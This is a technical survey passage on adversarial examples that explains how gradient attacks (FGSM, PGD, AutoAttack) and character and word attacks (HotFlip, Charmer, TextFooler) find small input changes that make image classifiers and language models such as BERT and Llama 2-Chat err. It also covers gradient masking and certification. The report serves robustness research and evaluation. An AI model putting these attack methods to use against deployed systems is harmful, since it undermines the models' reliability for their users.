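# Distance-Bounded Adversarial Testing and Whether Its Inputs Are Naturalistic

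## Test inputs made by small changes, and what "naturalistic" means

Distance-bounded adversarial testing is a method for finding errors in machine-learning models, especially classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. The tester takes an input that the model handles correctly, called the seed, and searches for a nearby input that the model gets wrong. The tester chooses how to measure distance and sets a limit, ε, on how far the new input may be from the seed. An adversarial example is an input deliberately constructed or chosen to make a model err. The method took its present form in research on image classifiers in 2013 and 2014 and has since spread to text. Its value as a test is disputed because the distance limit does not ensure that the new input is naturalistic, meaning similar to the inputs the system receives in ordinary use.

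The best-known case is a photograph of a panda in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, an image classifier, classified the photograph as a panda with 57.7% confidence. The researchers then moved each colour value up or down by 0.007, on GoogLeNet's numerical scale, in whichever direction increased the model's error. A person still sees the same panda in the changed picture, but GoogLeNet labelled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

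Text can't be changed that slightly, because even the smallest edit alters a whole character, which a reader can see. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a news item about the South African township of Soweto marking its hundredth birthday "in a mood of optimism". A classifier that reads text character by character labelled the item world news with 57% confidence. After "mood" was changed to "mooP", the classifier labelled it science and technology with 95% confidence, though no reader would take it for a science story.

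### Labels from nearby points

A test needs a correct answer to compare with the model's output, and software engineers call the difficulty of getting one the oracle problem. It is acute for classifiers because the correct answer is whatever a competent person would say, so a person has to look at each new test image. Starting from a seed, an input whose label is already known, avoids this work. Test generators make changes to the seed that are supposed to be too small to alter its label, as *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) explains. Every input near the seed is then given the seed's label, so a search can produce thousands of labeled test cases. *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes the same assumption, so it is still in use.

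The assumption that small changes preserve an image's class is as old as the method. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) expected a good network to withstand small changes because "small perturbation cannot change the object category of an image", though later in the paper they wrote more cautiously that tiny changes "do not normally" alter the class. For a seed x and a wrong label l, they searched for the smallest change r such that the classifier f gives f(x + r) = l and x + r is still a valid image. For every network and image they tried, they found a change that produced the wrong label. In one set of pictures, the classifier AlexNet labelled every altered photograph an ostrich.

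Goodfellow and colleagues made the labelling explicit a year later. They trained models on adversarial examples and likened this to a learner that asks a human to label new points, except that a "heuristic labeler" replaces the human and copies labels from nearby points. They also contrasted the practice with ordinary ways of enlarging a training set. Shifting an image sideways imitates variation expected in later data, whereas adversarial examples are "unlikely to occur naturally". Both early papers used closeness to obtain labels and did not offer it as a way to obtain realistic inputs.

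### Norms and edit distance

To a classifier, an image is a list of numbers. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, treat a colour image of h by w pixels as a vector of 3hw values, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. If x is the seed and x′ the changed image, the change is v = x′ − x, and a p-norm gives its size:

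$$\|v\|_p = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} |v_i|^p\right)^{1/p}$$

Three versions are in wide use.

- L0 is the number of values that differ, $\|v\|_0 = |\{i : v_i \neq 0\}|$. It is a count that shares the notation by convention, since the formula above does not work at p = 0. Carlini and Wagner count whole pixels rather than single colour values.
- L2 is ordinary straight-line distance, $\|v\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}$. It can stay small when a great many values each change a little.
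- L∞ is the largest change to any one value, $\|v\|_\infty = \max_i |v_i|$. Every value may move by up to ε, and nothing limits how many of them do.

The set of all inputs within distance ε of the seed is a norm ball, $\{x' : \|x' - x\|_p \le \varepsilon\}$.

The choice of norm matters a good deal, as a small case makes clear. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of colour photographs in ten classes. Each picture has 32 × 32 pixels and therefore 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. *VanillaBench* (2026), a comparison of image classifiers whose makers trained them to resist such changes, uses limits of 8/255 under L∞ and 0.5 under L2. The first amounts to eight of the 255 brightness steps in an 8-bit image. Suppose that every value moves by the full 8/255. The L2 size of the change is then

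$$\sqrt{3072 \times (8/255)^2} = \sqrt{3072} \times \frac{8}{255} \approx 55.4 \times 0.0314 \approx 1.74$$

which is more than three times the L2 limit. In the other direction, a picture in which a single value moves by 0.5, half of the whole range, stays within the L2 limit and exceeds the L∞ limit about sixteen times over. Neither ball contains the other. Robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a given attack and distance limit, therefore means little unless the norm and ε accompany it. At 8/255 the robust models in *VanillaBench* have robust accuracies of 27–64% on CIFAR-10, against 82–94% on unaltered pictures.

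The ball also contains a huge number of pictures. Away from pure black and pure white, each of the 3,072 values can take 17 levels (eight up, eight down, or unchanged), which makes 17^3072, or roughly 10^3780, distinct 8-bit pictures around one seed. People can be asked about only a handful of them, so testers have to assume that the rest keep the seed's label.

Goodfellow and colleagues gave two arguments about how small a limit has to be for the assumption to hold. The first is that digital images often store 8 bits per value and discard anything finer, so a classifier should not respond to a change below that precision. The panda's 0.007 corresponds to the smallest step of the 8-bit encoding, which is at the edge of what this argument covers. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they allowed 0.25, a quarter of the full range, and argued instead that each pixel is roughly ink or no ink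 and that people read the altered digits without difficulty. The usual limit for CIFAR-10, 8/255, is eight times the smallest step, so the precision argument does not cover it and only evidence about people can support it. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, remark that changes in the more recent work of the time are usually large enough to perceive.

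A norm only roughly measures how different two images look to people. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that no distance metric measures perceptual similarity perfectly. In an earlier experiment by Szegedy and colleagues, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made MNIST digits hardly readable, yet a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 made the network wrong every time.

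Text needs another measure, because letters are not quantities. Edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, define it by recursion. Write S₁ for the first character of a text S and S₂: for everything after it. Then

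$$d(S,S') = \begin{cases} |S| & \text{if } S' \text{ is empty} \\ |S'| & \text{if } S \text{ is empty} \\ d(S_{2:},S'_{2:}) & \text{if } S_1 = S'_1 \\ 1 + \min\{d(S_{2:},S'_{2:}),\ d(S_{2:},S'),\ d(S,S'_{2:})\} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The three terms in the last line stand for a substitution, a deletion and an insertion. "Hello" is at distance 1 from "Helo", "Hallo" and "Helloo", and at distance 2 from "Haloo".

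Edits can also be counted in words instead of characters, but then even one edit can change the correct label. Ebrahimi and colleagues give the example of "this was a good movie", where swapping "good" for "bad" reverses the sentiment. A classifier that changes its answer after the swap is right, but a test that copied the seed's label would record a failure. For character edits, they reduced this risk by requiring that the new string not be a word in the vocabulary. "MooP" is allowed because it has no other meaning. This rule helps keep the label correct by requiring misspellings, which also make the text less like ordinary writing.

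### Four properties

Descriptions of these inputs tend to run together four properties that can come apart.

| Property | Meaning | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Imperceptible | People do not notice the change | The seed |
| Label-preserving | People still give the input the seed's correct label | The seed's label |
| Valid | People recognise the input as a member of the task's domain, whatever its label | The domain |
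| Naturalistic | The input resembles those the system meets in ordinary use | The system's working data |

An imperceptible change preserves the label and keeps the input valid, because people who notice no difference will give the new input the seed's label and so recognise it as a member of the domain. Neither label preservation nor validity implies imperceptibility. "MooP" is easy to notice, but it leaves the topic of the news item unchanged. An input can also be valid without keeping the seed's label. In the study by Riccio and Tonella, one generator started from a house number 5 and produced a picture that people read as a 1.

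An input can be valid without being naturalistic. Riccio and Tonella mention a digitally modified image of a dog that looks extremely unrealistic, though people may still recognise it as an animal. The film review with "bad" in it is the opposite of "mooP", because it is ordinary English with the wrong label. Natural inputs can also be invalid. A picture of a car is not a valid input for an animal classifier, yet a wildlife camera beside a road will photograph cars.

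The altered panda is harder to classify as naturalistic or not. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) still defines an adversarial example as "a naturally-looking input", and the panda does look natural to the eye. But an input can look like ordinary data without turning up in it. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image rarely finds. *A.I. Robustness* (Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 380 papers, separates adversarial changes from natural ones such as the grainy noise of a photograph in poor light, which people may well notice but which cameras produce all the time. Looking natural to people is weak evidence that an altered image is naturalistic, because the model is responding to differences that people miss.

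The literature has no settled vocabulary for these ideas, and "valid" is the least consistent term. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) calls a text valid if people give it the same label as the original. The review with "bad" in it is invalid by that definition but valid by Riccio and Tonella's. From here on, this report uses the four terms as defined in the table above, whatever wording a paper uses.

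| Source | Its word | What the word means there | Term here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riccio and Tonella | valid | A person can confidently assign a label from the domain | valid |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | valid | People see the same label as in the original | label-preserving |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | natural | People believe that a human wrote the text | one part of naturalistic |
| Abad Rocamora and colleagues | imperceptible | People keep the label and suspect no attack | label-preserving, and unsuspicious |
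| Gilmer and colleagues | content-preserving | The original content survives, down to the particular person in a picture | label-preserving, or stricter |
| Gilmer and colleagues | non-suspicious | A person would take it for a real input | close to naturalistic |

A distance limit constrains only the gap between an input and its seed. If the gap is small enough, the change is imperceptible, so the input keeps its seed's label and remains valid, but how small that is depends on people and on the task. Testers who reuse the seed's label need the change to preserve it, or they will miscount failures. To predict errors in service, they also need naturalistic inputs. Riccio and Tonella doubt that pixel-level changes produce such inputs, because similar corruptions hardly ever occur outside a faulty camera, and they consider these tests more relevant to security than to ordinary functional testing.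 Mzoughi and colleagues have a related worry, that simple distance measures miss much of human perception, so tests that pass them may not reflect real-world scenarios. Security testing has its own requirements, which depend on what an attacker wants and can do.

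## How the search works on images

The norm ball around one small photograph holds far too many pictures to try in turn, so the tester needs a guide to the ones worth trying. The usual guide is the loss, the quantity that training makes small. For a classifier this is normally the cross-entropy, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the model assigns to the correct label y. The loss is close to zero when the model is confident and right, and it grows as p_y falls. Training changes the model to lower the loss. The search keeps the model fixed and changes the picture to raise it:

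$$\max_{\delta}\ L(f(x+\delta),\,y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon \ \text{ and } \ x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

Here x is the seed, δ is the change, f is the model and n is the number of colour values. The last condition keeps every value within the range that an image file can store. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, describe the loss L as a surrogate. The tester wants a wrong label, but "right or wrong" has no slope to follow, so the search uses the loss, which changes smoothly.

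That slope is the gradient, ∇ₓL, a list with one entry for each colour value. Each entry is the rate at which the loss changes when that value alone increases slightly. Backpropagation, the algorithm used to compute gradients during training, also computes this one. It requires the model's weights, so these attacks are white-box, meaning the attacker has full access to the model.

### One step: the gradient sign method

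For a small change, the loss is roughly L(x) + Σ gᵢδᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient entry for value i. Under L∞ each δᵢ may lie anywhere between −ε and ε, whatever the others do. The sum is therefore largest when every δᵢ has the full size ε and the same sign as gᵢ:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

This is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues used on the panda. They explained its strength with a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of the inputs. If there are n weights of average magnitude m, the change moves the score by εmn. The limit ε stays the same as pictures get larger, but the effect grows with n. Changes of the same size with random signs mostly cancel out, and typically move the score by only about εm√n if the weights have similar magnitudes. For a CIFAR-10 picture, with 3,072 values, the chosen signs move the score about 55 times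 as far as random ones.

One step caused high error rates in the undefended models of 2014. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, a simple linear classifier got 99.9% of the altered digits wrong, and a small neural network got 89.4% wrong with an average confidence of 97.6%. The method is exact for a two-class linear model, because the gradient's signs are the same everywhere. The error rate of one such model, trained to tell 3s from 7s, rose from 1.6% to 99%. In a deep network, the gradient can change direction within the ball, so a single long step may go in the wrong direction.

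### Many steps: projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues argued for using it as a general-purpose attack. Under L∞, PGD runs as follows.

1. Start from a random point in the ball, by drawing each entry of δ between −ε and ε.
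2. Compute the gradient at the current picture and move every value by a step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
3. Project the result back into the ball. Any entry of δ above ε becomes ε, any entry below −ε becomes −ε, and any colour value outside the range 0 to 1 moves to the nearer end.
4. Repeat the second and third steps a fixed number of times, and check whether the model now gives a wrong label.

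In symbols, with Π for the projection, each round computes

$$\delta^{t+1} = \Pi\left(\delta^{t} + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x+\delta^t),y))\right)$$

Under L2, the step follows the gradient itself instead of its signs, and if δ is longer than ε, the projection shrinks it to length ε.

Two pixels are enough to show the mechanics. Suppose that their grey values are 0.60 and 0.30, that ε is 0.10 under L∞, and that there are only two labels. Let s be the model's score for the correct label minus its score for the other one, and suppose that

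$$s = 0.5 - \delta_1 - 2\delta_2 + 60\,\delta_1\delta_2$$

The model is correct as long as s is positive, and the loss, log(1 + e⁻ˢ), rises as s falls. At the seed, the slopes of s with respect to the two pixels are −1 and −2, so the gradient sign method raises both pixels by 0.10 to try to lower s. The linear estimate puts s at 0.2, but the product term raises it to 0.8, which makes the model more confident in the correct label than it was at the seed.

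PGD with α = 0.04 does better from a suitable starting point:

| Stage | δ₁ | δ₂ | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | −0.03 | 0.04 | 0.378 |
| After the first step | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.074 |
| After the second step, before projection | −0.11 | 0.12 | −0.422 |
| After the second step and projection | −0.10 | 0.10 | −0.200 |

The final picture has the values 0.50 and 0.40, and the model gets it wrong. But the outcome depends on where the search starts. From δ = (0.04, 0.05), the first step leads to (0.00, 0.01) and the second leads back to (0.04, 0.05). The search alternates between these two points forever, with s at 0.48 at both, and never reaches the error in the corner of the ball.

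Testers guard against this by restarting the search from other random points. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 points around individual test images. The runs ended at many different pictures, but with similar losses. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated pictures with a much higher loss might exist.

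### Searching for the smallest change

PGD answers a yes-or-no question about one limit. The other main approach drops the limit and asks how small a change can be and still cause an error:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+\delta) \neq y \ \text{ and } \ x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

Szegedy and colleagues ran this type of search in 2013, and Carlini and Wagner's well-known attack is another example. Both groups replaced the requirement that the model err with a penalty, added it to the size of the change, and adjusted the penalty's weight until they had the smallest change that still caused an error. The penalty depends on logits, the raw scores z that a model converts into probabilities. The search raises the highest wrong logit minus the correct one, max zᵢ − z_y, which is positive exactly when the model errs.

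In the two-pixel example, the smallest change that causes an error lowers the first pixel and raises the second by the same amount t. Then s = 0.5 − t − 60t², which reaches zero at t = 1/12, or about 0.083. The model withstands every change up to a limit of 0.08 but fails at a limit of 0.10. Testing at only one of these limits would not show how close the other result is.

Once a tester has found the smallest change that fools the model on each test image, they can plot robust accuracy against the distance limit ε. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) plotted these curves for 30 robust models and argued that rankings at a single limit are unstable. When they varied the limit under L2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places in the ranking. Rankings also changed with the norm, and the CIFAR-10 model with the best overall curve under L∞ fell in the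 bottom half under each of the three other norms they tried.

### Failed attacks and broken defences

Anyone can confirm an error found by a search by running the model on the image. A search that finds no error proves little, because it may have missed one, as in the cycling example. Robust accuracy under any particular attack is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, the share of test images with no error anywhere in their ball. Minimum-norm attacks have the same weakness, since the smallest change they find may not be the smallest that causes an error.

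A model's measured accuracy can depend heavily on the attack used. At a limit of 8/255, one of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 models had an accuracy of 56.1% under the gradient sign method, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps.

A defence can widen this gap by accident, through gradient masking. The errors are still in the ball, but the gradient no longer leads to them. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) warns that such a defence can make gradient attacks fail without reducing the space of adversarial changes. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, distinguishes three causes:

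- The defence includes a step with no useful slope. Rounding pixel values to a few levels would be one case, since the output is flat almost everywhere and then jumps.
- The defence is random, so the gradient differs from one run to the next.
- The defence passes the picture through so many rounds of computation that the gradient shrinks to nothing or becomes enormous.

An attacker who knows the defence can often get around these obstacles, for instance by computing the gradient as if the rounding were absent, or by averaging it over many random runs. Attacks tailored to a defence are called adaptive. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes adaptive attacks that circumvented seven of the nine defences it examined from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020)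 circumvented all thirteen of the later defences they examined, even though the designers had tried adaptive attacks themselves. No single strategy would have worked on every defence.

The scale of the logits alone can also cause masking. If the correct logit exceeds another by 110, the other label's probability is about 10⁻⁴⁸, which 32-bit arithmetic stores as zero. When this happens for every wrong label, the gradient of the cross-entropy is also zero. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 model whose gradient was zero in almost every entry, so PGD made no progress. They divided all the model's logits by a constant, which doesn't change its decisions, and the same attack then gave a much more accurate measurement of its robustness.

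A simple check can identify the worst cases. At an L∞ limit of 0.5, the search can turn every picture into the same plain grey square, and no model can tell identical squares apart. According to *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022), any model without gradient masking should therefore have 0% accuracy at that limit. A higher score shows that the attack failed. Mądry and colleagues apply the same reasoning to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at a limit of 0.7.

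### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein responded with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings for the tester to tune. A model counts as robust on an image only if it withstands all four.

Two of the attacks are versions of Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size. It begins with a step of 2ε and halves it at set checkpoints if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving. After each halving it returns to the best picture so far. In the cycling two-pixel example, cutting the step from 0.04 to 0.02 is enough to break the cycle, and the search reaches an error six steps later. One version uses the cross-entropy. The other uses a loss designed to be immune to rescaled logits, whose basic form is

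$$\text{DLR} = \frac{z_{\text{wrong}} - z_{\text{correct}}}{z_{\text{first}} - z_{\text{third}}}$$

The numerator is the highest wrong logit minus the correct one, and the denominator is the highest logit of all minus the third-highest. Multiplying all the logits by a constant scales both equally, so the loss stays the same. The third attack, FAB, is a minimum-norm attack. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, so a useless gradient doesn't stop it. It tries changes and observes the model's output, up to 5,000 times per image.

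Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, it found lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop was more than ten percentage points. They proposed it as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. It restricts the kinds of model it accepts, because a standard attack is not reliable on all of them. It also includes results from adaptive attacks, so that each entry shows the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports that AutoAttack can fail on randomised models, because its version for them contains only gradient attacks, which masking can defeat. Square Attack can get past masking in a single model, but combining several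 such models at random stops it too. Tramèr and colleagues argue that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

For the models that dominate the leaderboard, though, the remaining error in the L∞ scores looks small. Scionis and colleagues built sets of minimum-norm attacks using 17 models and tested them on 13 others. At the standard L∞ limits, their attacks were on average 0.2 points weaker than AutoAttack. Under L2, they were on average 1.5 points stronger, and they cut one ImageNet model's robust accuracy from 20.3% to 15.5%. All the attacks in their pool rely on gradients, so the comparison could not detect masking that defeats gradient attacks in general.

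### Current scores

*VanillaBench* gives the best RobustBench results as of July 2026 and the accuracy of the best ordinary models on unaltered pictures. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Data and limit | Best robust accuracy | Same model, unaltered pictures | Best ordinary model, unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
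| CIFAR-10, L∞, 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.60% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞, 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, L∞, 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.00% |

The top of the CIFAR-10 range is 75.28%. A figure caption in *VanillaBench* gives 64%, but the paper's text contradicts it. All four leading models were made with MeanSparse, a method from 2024, and the leaderboard's newest entry is from the same year. The best CIFAR-10 model still fails on about a quarter of the test images, although ordinary models make almost no mistakes at the same task when the pictures are unaltered.

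Most of the progress has come from adversarial training, which puts the search inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues write the aim as

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y)\right]$$

where θ stands for the model's weights and the expectation is an average over the training data. For each batch of images, the trainer runs PGD against the current model and then updates the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, which keep their original labels. The attack used in training has to be strong. At larger limits, networks trained on single-step changes learned to handle those and had no robustness to PGD. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes gave up on the task altogether and assigned every image to one class.

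A training step that includes a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, according to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They reached 74% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 300 million synthetic training images. Extrapolating from many smaller runs, they predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90% however much computing power goes into current methods. They estimate that human accuracy on AutoAttack's images is about the same.

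### Certificates from random noise

A certificate avoids the problem of failed attacks by proving that a region contains no change of label. The best-known way to get one for a large image classifier is randomised smoothing, which builds a new classifier out of an existing one. The tester adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value, records the model's label, and repeats this many times. The smoothed classifier's answer is the most frequent label. If the model gives label A to a share p_A of all possible noisy copies, and p_A is above one half, then the smoothed classifier answers A for every picture within L2 distance

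$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

of the original, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved this result in 2019.

Moving the picture by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ, but the old and new clouds still overlap. The formula follows from this overlap, which limits how far p_A can fall. In the worst case, a flat boundary perpendicular to δ separates the pictures labelled A from the rest, and p_A falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ). This value remains above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than R. The argument assumes nothing about the model's internals, so it holds even when gradients are masked.

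With σ = 0.25 and p_A = 0.99, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58, which covers the usual L2 limit for CIFAR-10. The usual L∞ limit of 8/255 is much harder to cover, because the corners of the L∞ ball lie at an L2 distance of 1.74 from the image. The tester can only estimate p_A from samples, so even if the model gives label A to all of 100,000 noisy copies, the tester can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p_A is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of 0.95. Increasing σ extends the radius only if the model can still recognise the picture under heavier noise. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that certified radii are typically smaller than imperceptible changes, and that smoothing requires substantial extra computation.

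### No term for resemblance to real images

Real photographs enter the search only as seeds. After that, the loss depends only on the correct label and the model's output for the changed picture. If two pictures produce the same output, they have the same loss, even if one could be a photograph and the other has a pattern that no camera produces. Neither the PGD objective nor the minimum-norm objective has the further term that a search would need to favour realistic pictures. One such term is λ log q(x + δ), where q estimates how probable a picture is among real photographs and λ sets the term's weight.

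The projection limits only the size of the change and the range of the colour values, so it doesn't keep the image naturalistic either. A p-norm ignores where the changes are, so a soft shadow across one corner has the same norm as speckle made by scattering the same pixel changes across the picture. The ball also excludes a lot of ordinary variation. For example, shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel breaks the 8/255 limit wherever neighbouring pixels differ by more than eight brightness steps. Minimum-norm attacks favour images close to the seed, but they measure closeness with the same norms.

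For a linear classifier that separates 3s from 7s, the most damaging change is ε times the signs of the model's weights, with one overall sign for 3s and the opposite one for 7s. This change depends only on the digit's class, so every 3 gets the same pattern. Goodfellow and colleagues remark that a person would not readily connect the pattern with the difference between a 3 and a 7.

Any resemblance the result has to real images therefore comes from the seed and a small ε. Mądry and colleagues chose the norm ball to capture perceptual similarity and called for more comprehensive measures of it. Bartoldson and colleagues want attacks to produce only images that still fit their original label. That would fix the labelling problem but still allow noise patterns that no camera produces.

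## How the search works on text

Gradients are useful on images because an attack can change a colour value slightly in the direction that raises the loss. A search on text has to change whole characters or words, so a gradient can only suggest which edits to try. Abad Rocamora and colleagues note that finding the most damaging edits is NP-hard even when the classifier is mathematically simple (convex), so no known method solves every case quickly. Practical attacks guess which edits will be damaging and check them by running the model.

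### Counting edits and neighbours

Programs usually compute edit distance by filling in a table. Each cell holds the distance between the first few letters of one word and the first few letters of the other. For "good" and "bad" the table is:

| | (nothing) | b | ba | bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| g | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| go | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| goo | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| good | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

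The first row and column count only insertions and deletions. In every other cell, if the last letters of the two pieces match, the value is the same as the one diagonally up and to the left. If they differ, it is one more than the smallest of the values above, to the left and on that diagonal. The bottom right cell gives the answer of three edits, which are deleting one "o", replacing "g" with "b", and replacing the other "o" with "a".

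The number of texts within a few edits grows very fast. For example, "the film was good" has 17 characters including spaces, and the alphabet has 27 symbols (26 letters and the space).

- Substitutions: each of the 17 characters can become any of 26 others, which gives 17 × 26 = 442 texts.
- Insertions: 27 symbols can go into any of 18 places, which makes 486. Inserting a copy of a character just before it or just after it gives the same text, so 17 of these are duplicates and 469 remain.
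- Deletions: there are 17, but dropping either "o" of "good" leaves "god", so 16 are distinct.

A short text can have 927 neighbours one edit away. Two edits away, insertions alone give 116,091 distinct texts and substitutions alone another 91,936. Texts in ordinary test data can have far more neighbours. AG-News, a collection of news items sorted by topic, uses 82 symbols and has texts of up to 844 characters, so by the same count its longest text has about 137,000 neighbours one edit away.

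Most of the 927 strings contain a misspelling, such as "thq film was good". A few are ordinary English, like "the firm was good", which is no longer about a film.

### Changing characters: HotFlip

HotFlip, the attack by Ebrahimi and colleagues that produced "mooP", uses the gradient to rank substitutions. The classifier receives each character as a list with one entry per symbol, where the entry for the actual symbol is 1 and all the others are 0. Changing a character from a to b turns one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to these entries, the estimated change in the loss is

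$$g_b - g_a$$

One run of the model and one gradient computation are therefore enough to score all 442 substitutions in "the film was good". Measuring their effects exactly would take 442 runs. The estimates are rough because they assume a constant slope from the seed over the jump from 0 to 1. HotFlip treats an insertion or deletion as a series of substitutions, since every later character in the word shifts by one place.

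HotFlip combines several edits using a beam search. It keeps the ten most promising edited texts, recomputes the gradient for each, extends each by another edit and again keeps the best ten. In tests on AG-News, where it was allowed to change up to 10% of the characters, HotFlip made the classifier give a wrong label with at least 90% confidence on more than nine texts in ten. When the wrong label needed only more than 50% confidence, HotFlip changed 4.18% of the characters on average.

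The classifier's internal representations suggest why such small edits work. Ebrahimi and colleagues found the known words that the classifier represented most similarly to each misspelling. For "loral", made from "local", the nearest was "moral", and for "taln", made from "talk", it was "tall". A person would usually recover the intended word from context, but the classifier's representation of each misspelling was closest to that of a different word.

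### Changing characters: Charmer

HotFlip needs the model's gradients, and its character edits work only on models that take single characters as input. Most language models take tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Charmer, an attack that Abad Rocamora and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs only the model's output scores.

1. Add an empty slot before, between and after all the characters. A text of l characters then has 2l + 1 positions, and changing one position covers every kind of edit. Filling a slot is an insertion, and emptying a character's position is a deletion.
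2. Put a space in each position in turn (or remove the space, if there is one already) and run the model. Keep the 20 positions where this raises the loss most. The loss is again the highest wrong logit minus the correct one.
3. At each of these positions, try every symbol in the alphabet and also try deletion. Keep the text with the highest loss.
4. Stop if the model's label is now wrong. Otherwise go back to the first step with the edited text, up to a limit of 10 edits, or 20 for news items.

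The second step avoids most of the runs that an exhaustive search would need. In SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, a sentence has 214 positions on average and the alphabet has 55 symbols, so trying every symbol at every position would take about 12,000 runs per edit. Charmer needs about 1,330. It can miss combinations of edits that work only together, because it never reconsiders an earlier edit.

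Charmer succeeded against BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, on every SST-2 sentence that BERT had classified correctly, with an average of 1.47 edits. A faster version succeeded on 95% of sentences against Llama 2-Chat, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, with an average of 2.55 edits.

The most common edits inserted punctuation and special symbols, as in "for$ce". The search picks whichever symbol does the most damage, regardless of whether a person would be likely to type it by mistake. Sometimes the edit also changes a word that the meaning of the sentence depends on. In a sentence about articles that "are not able to be searched", Charmer changed "not" to "Got", which removed the only negation. A reader might guess the original word, but could also reasonably conclude that the articles can be searched.

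Rules that keep edits closer to ordinary typing errors can greatly reduce an attack's success rate. Earlier work on defences had allowed only lowercase letters, protected the first and last letters of each word, left words of fewer than four letters unchanged and permitted one edit per word. Under these rules, Charmer succeeded on 0.96% of sentences against a defence that replaces each word with a code shared by similar spellings. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues dropped only the lowercase rule, Charmer succeeded on 98.09%. They concluded that the defence gave a false sense of robustness. That conclusion is fair for a security test, but the result under the stricter rules may better predict how well the defence works against real typing errors.

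### Replacing words: TextFooler

Word substitutions avoid misspellings, but they can change the meaning, so these attacks need filters. When Ebrahimi and colleagues tried HotFlip on words as well, they required each replacement to have a similar word vector and the same part of speech as the original, and they left function words such as "the" unchanged. With at most two replacements per sentence, only 41 attacks succeeded, on 2% of the SST-2 sentences the classifier had labeled correctly. Some of the replacements were quite sensible, such as changing "good" to "terrific" where a scathing review said the film's title was a good name for it.

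TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, keeps the altered sentence above a minimum similarity to the original but sets no fixed limit on the number of words it changes. Like Charmer, it needs only the model's output scores.

1. Rank the words by influence. Delete each word in turn and record how far the model's score for the correct label falls. If the deletion changes the label, add the rise in the new label's score. Remove function words from the ranking.
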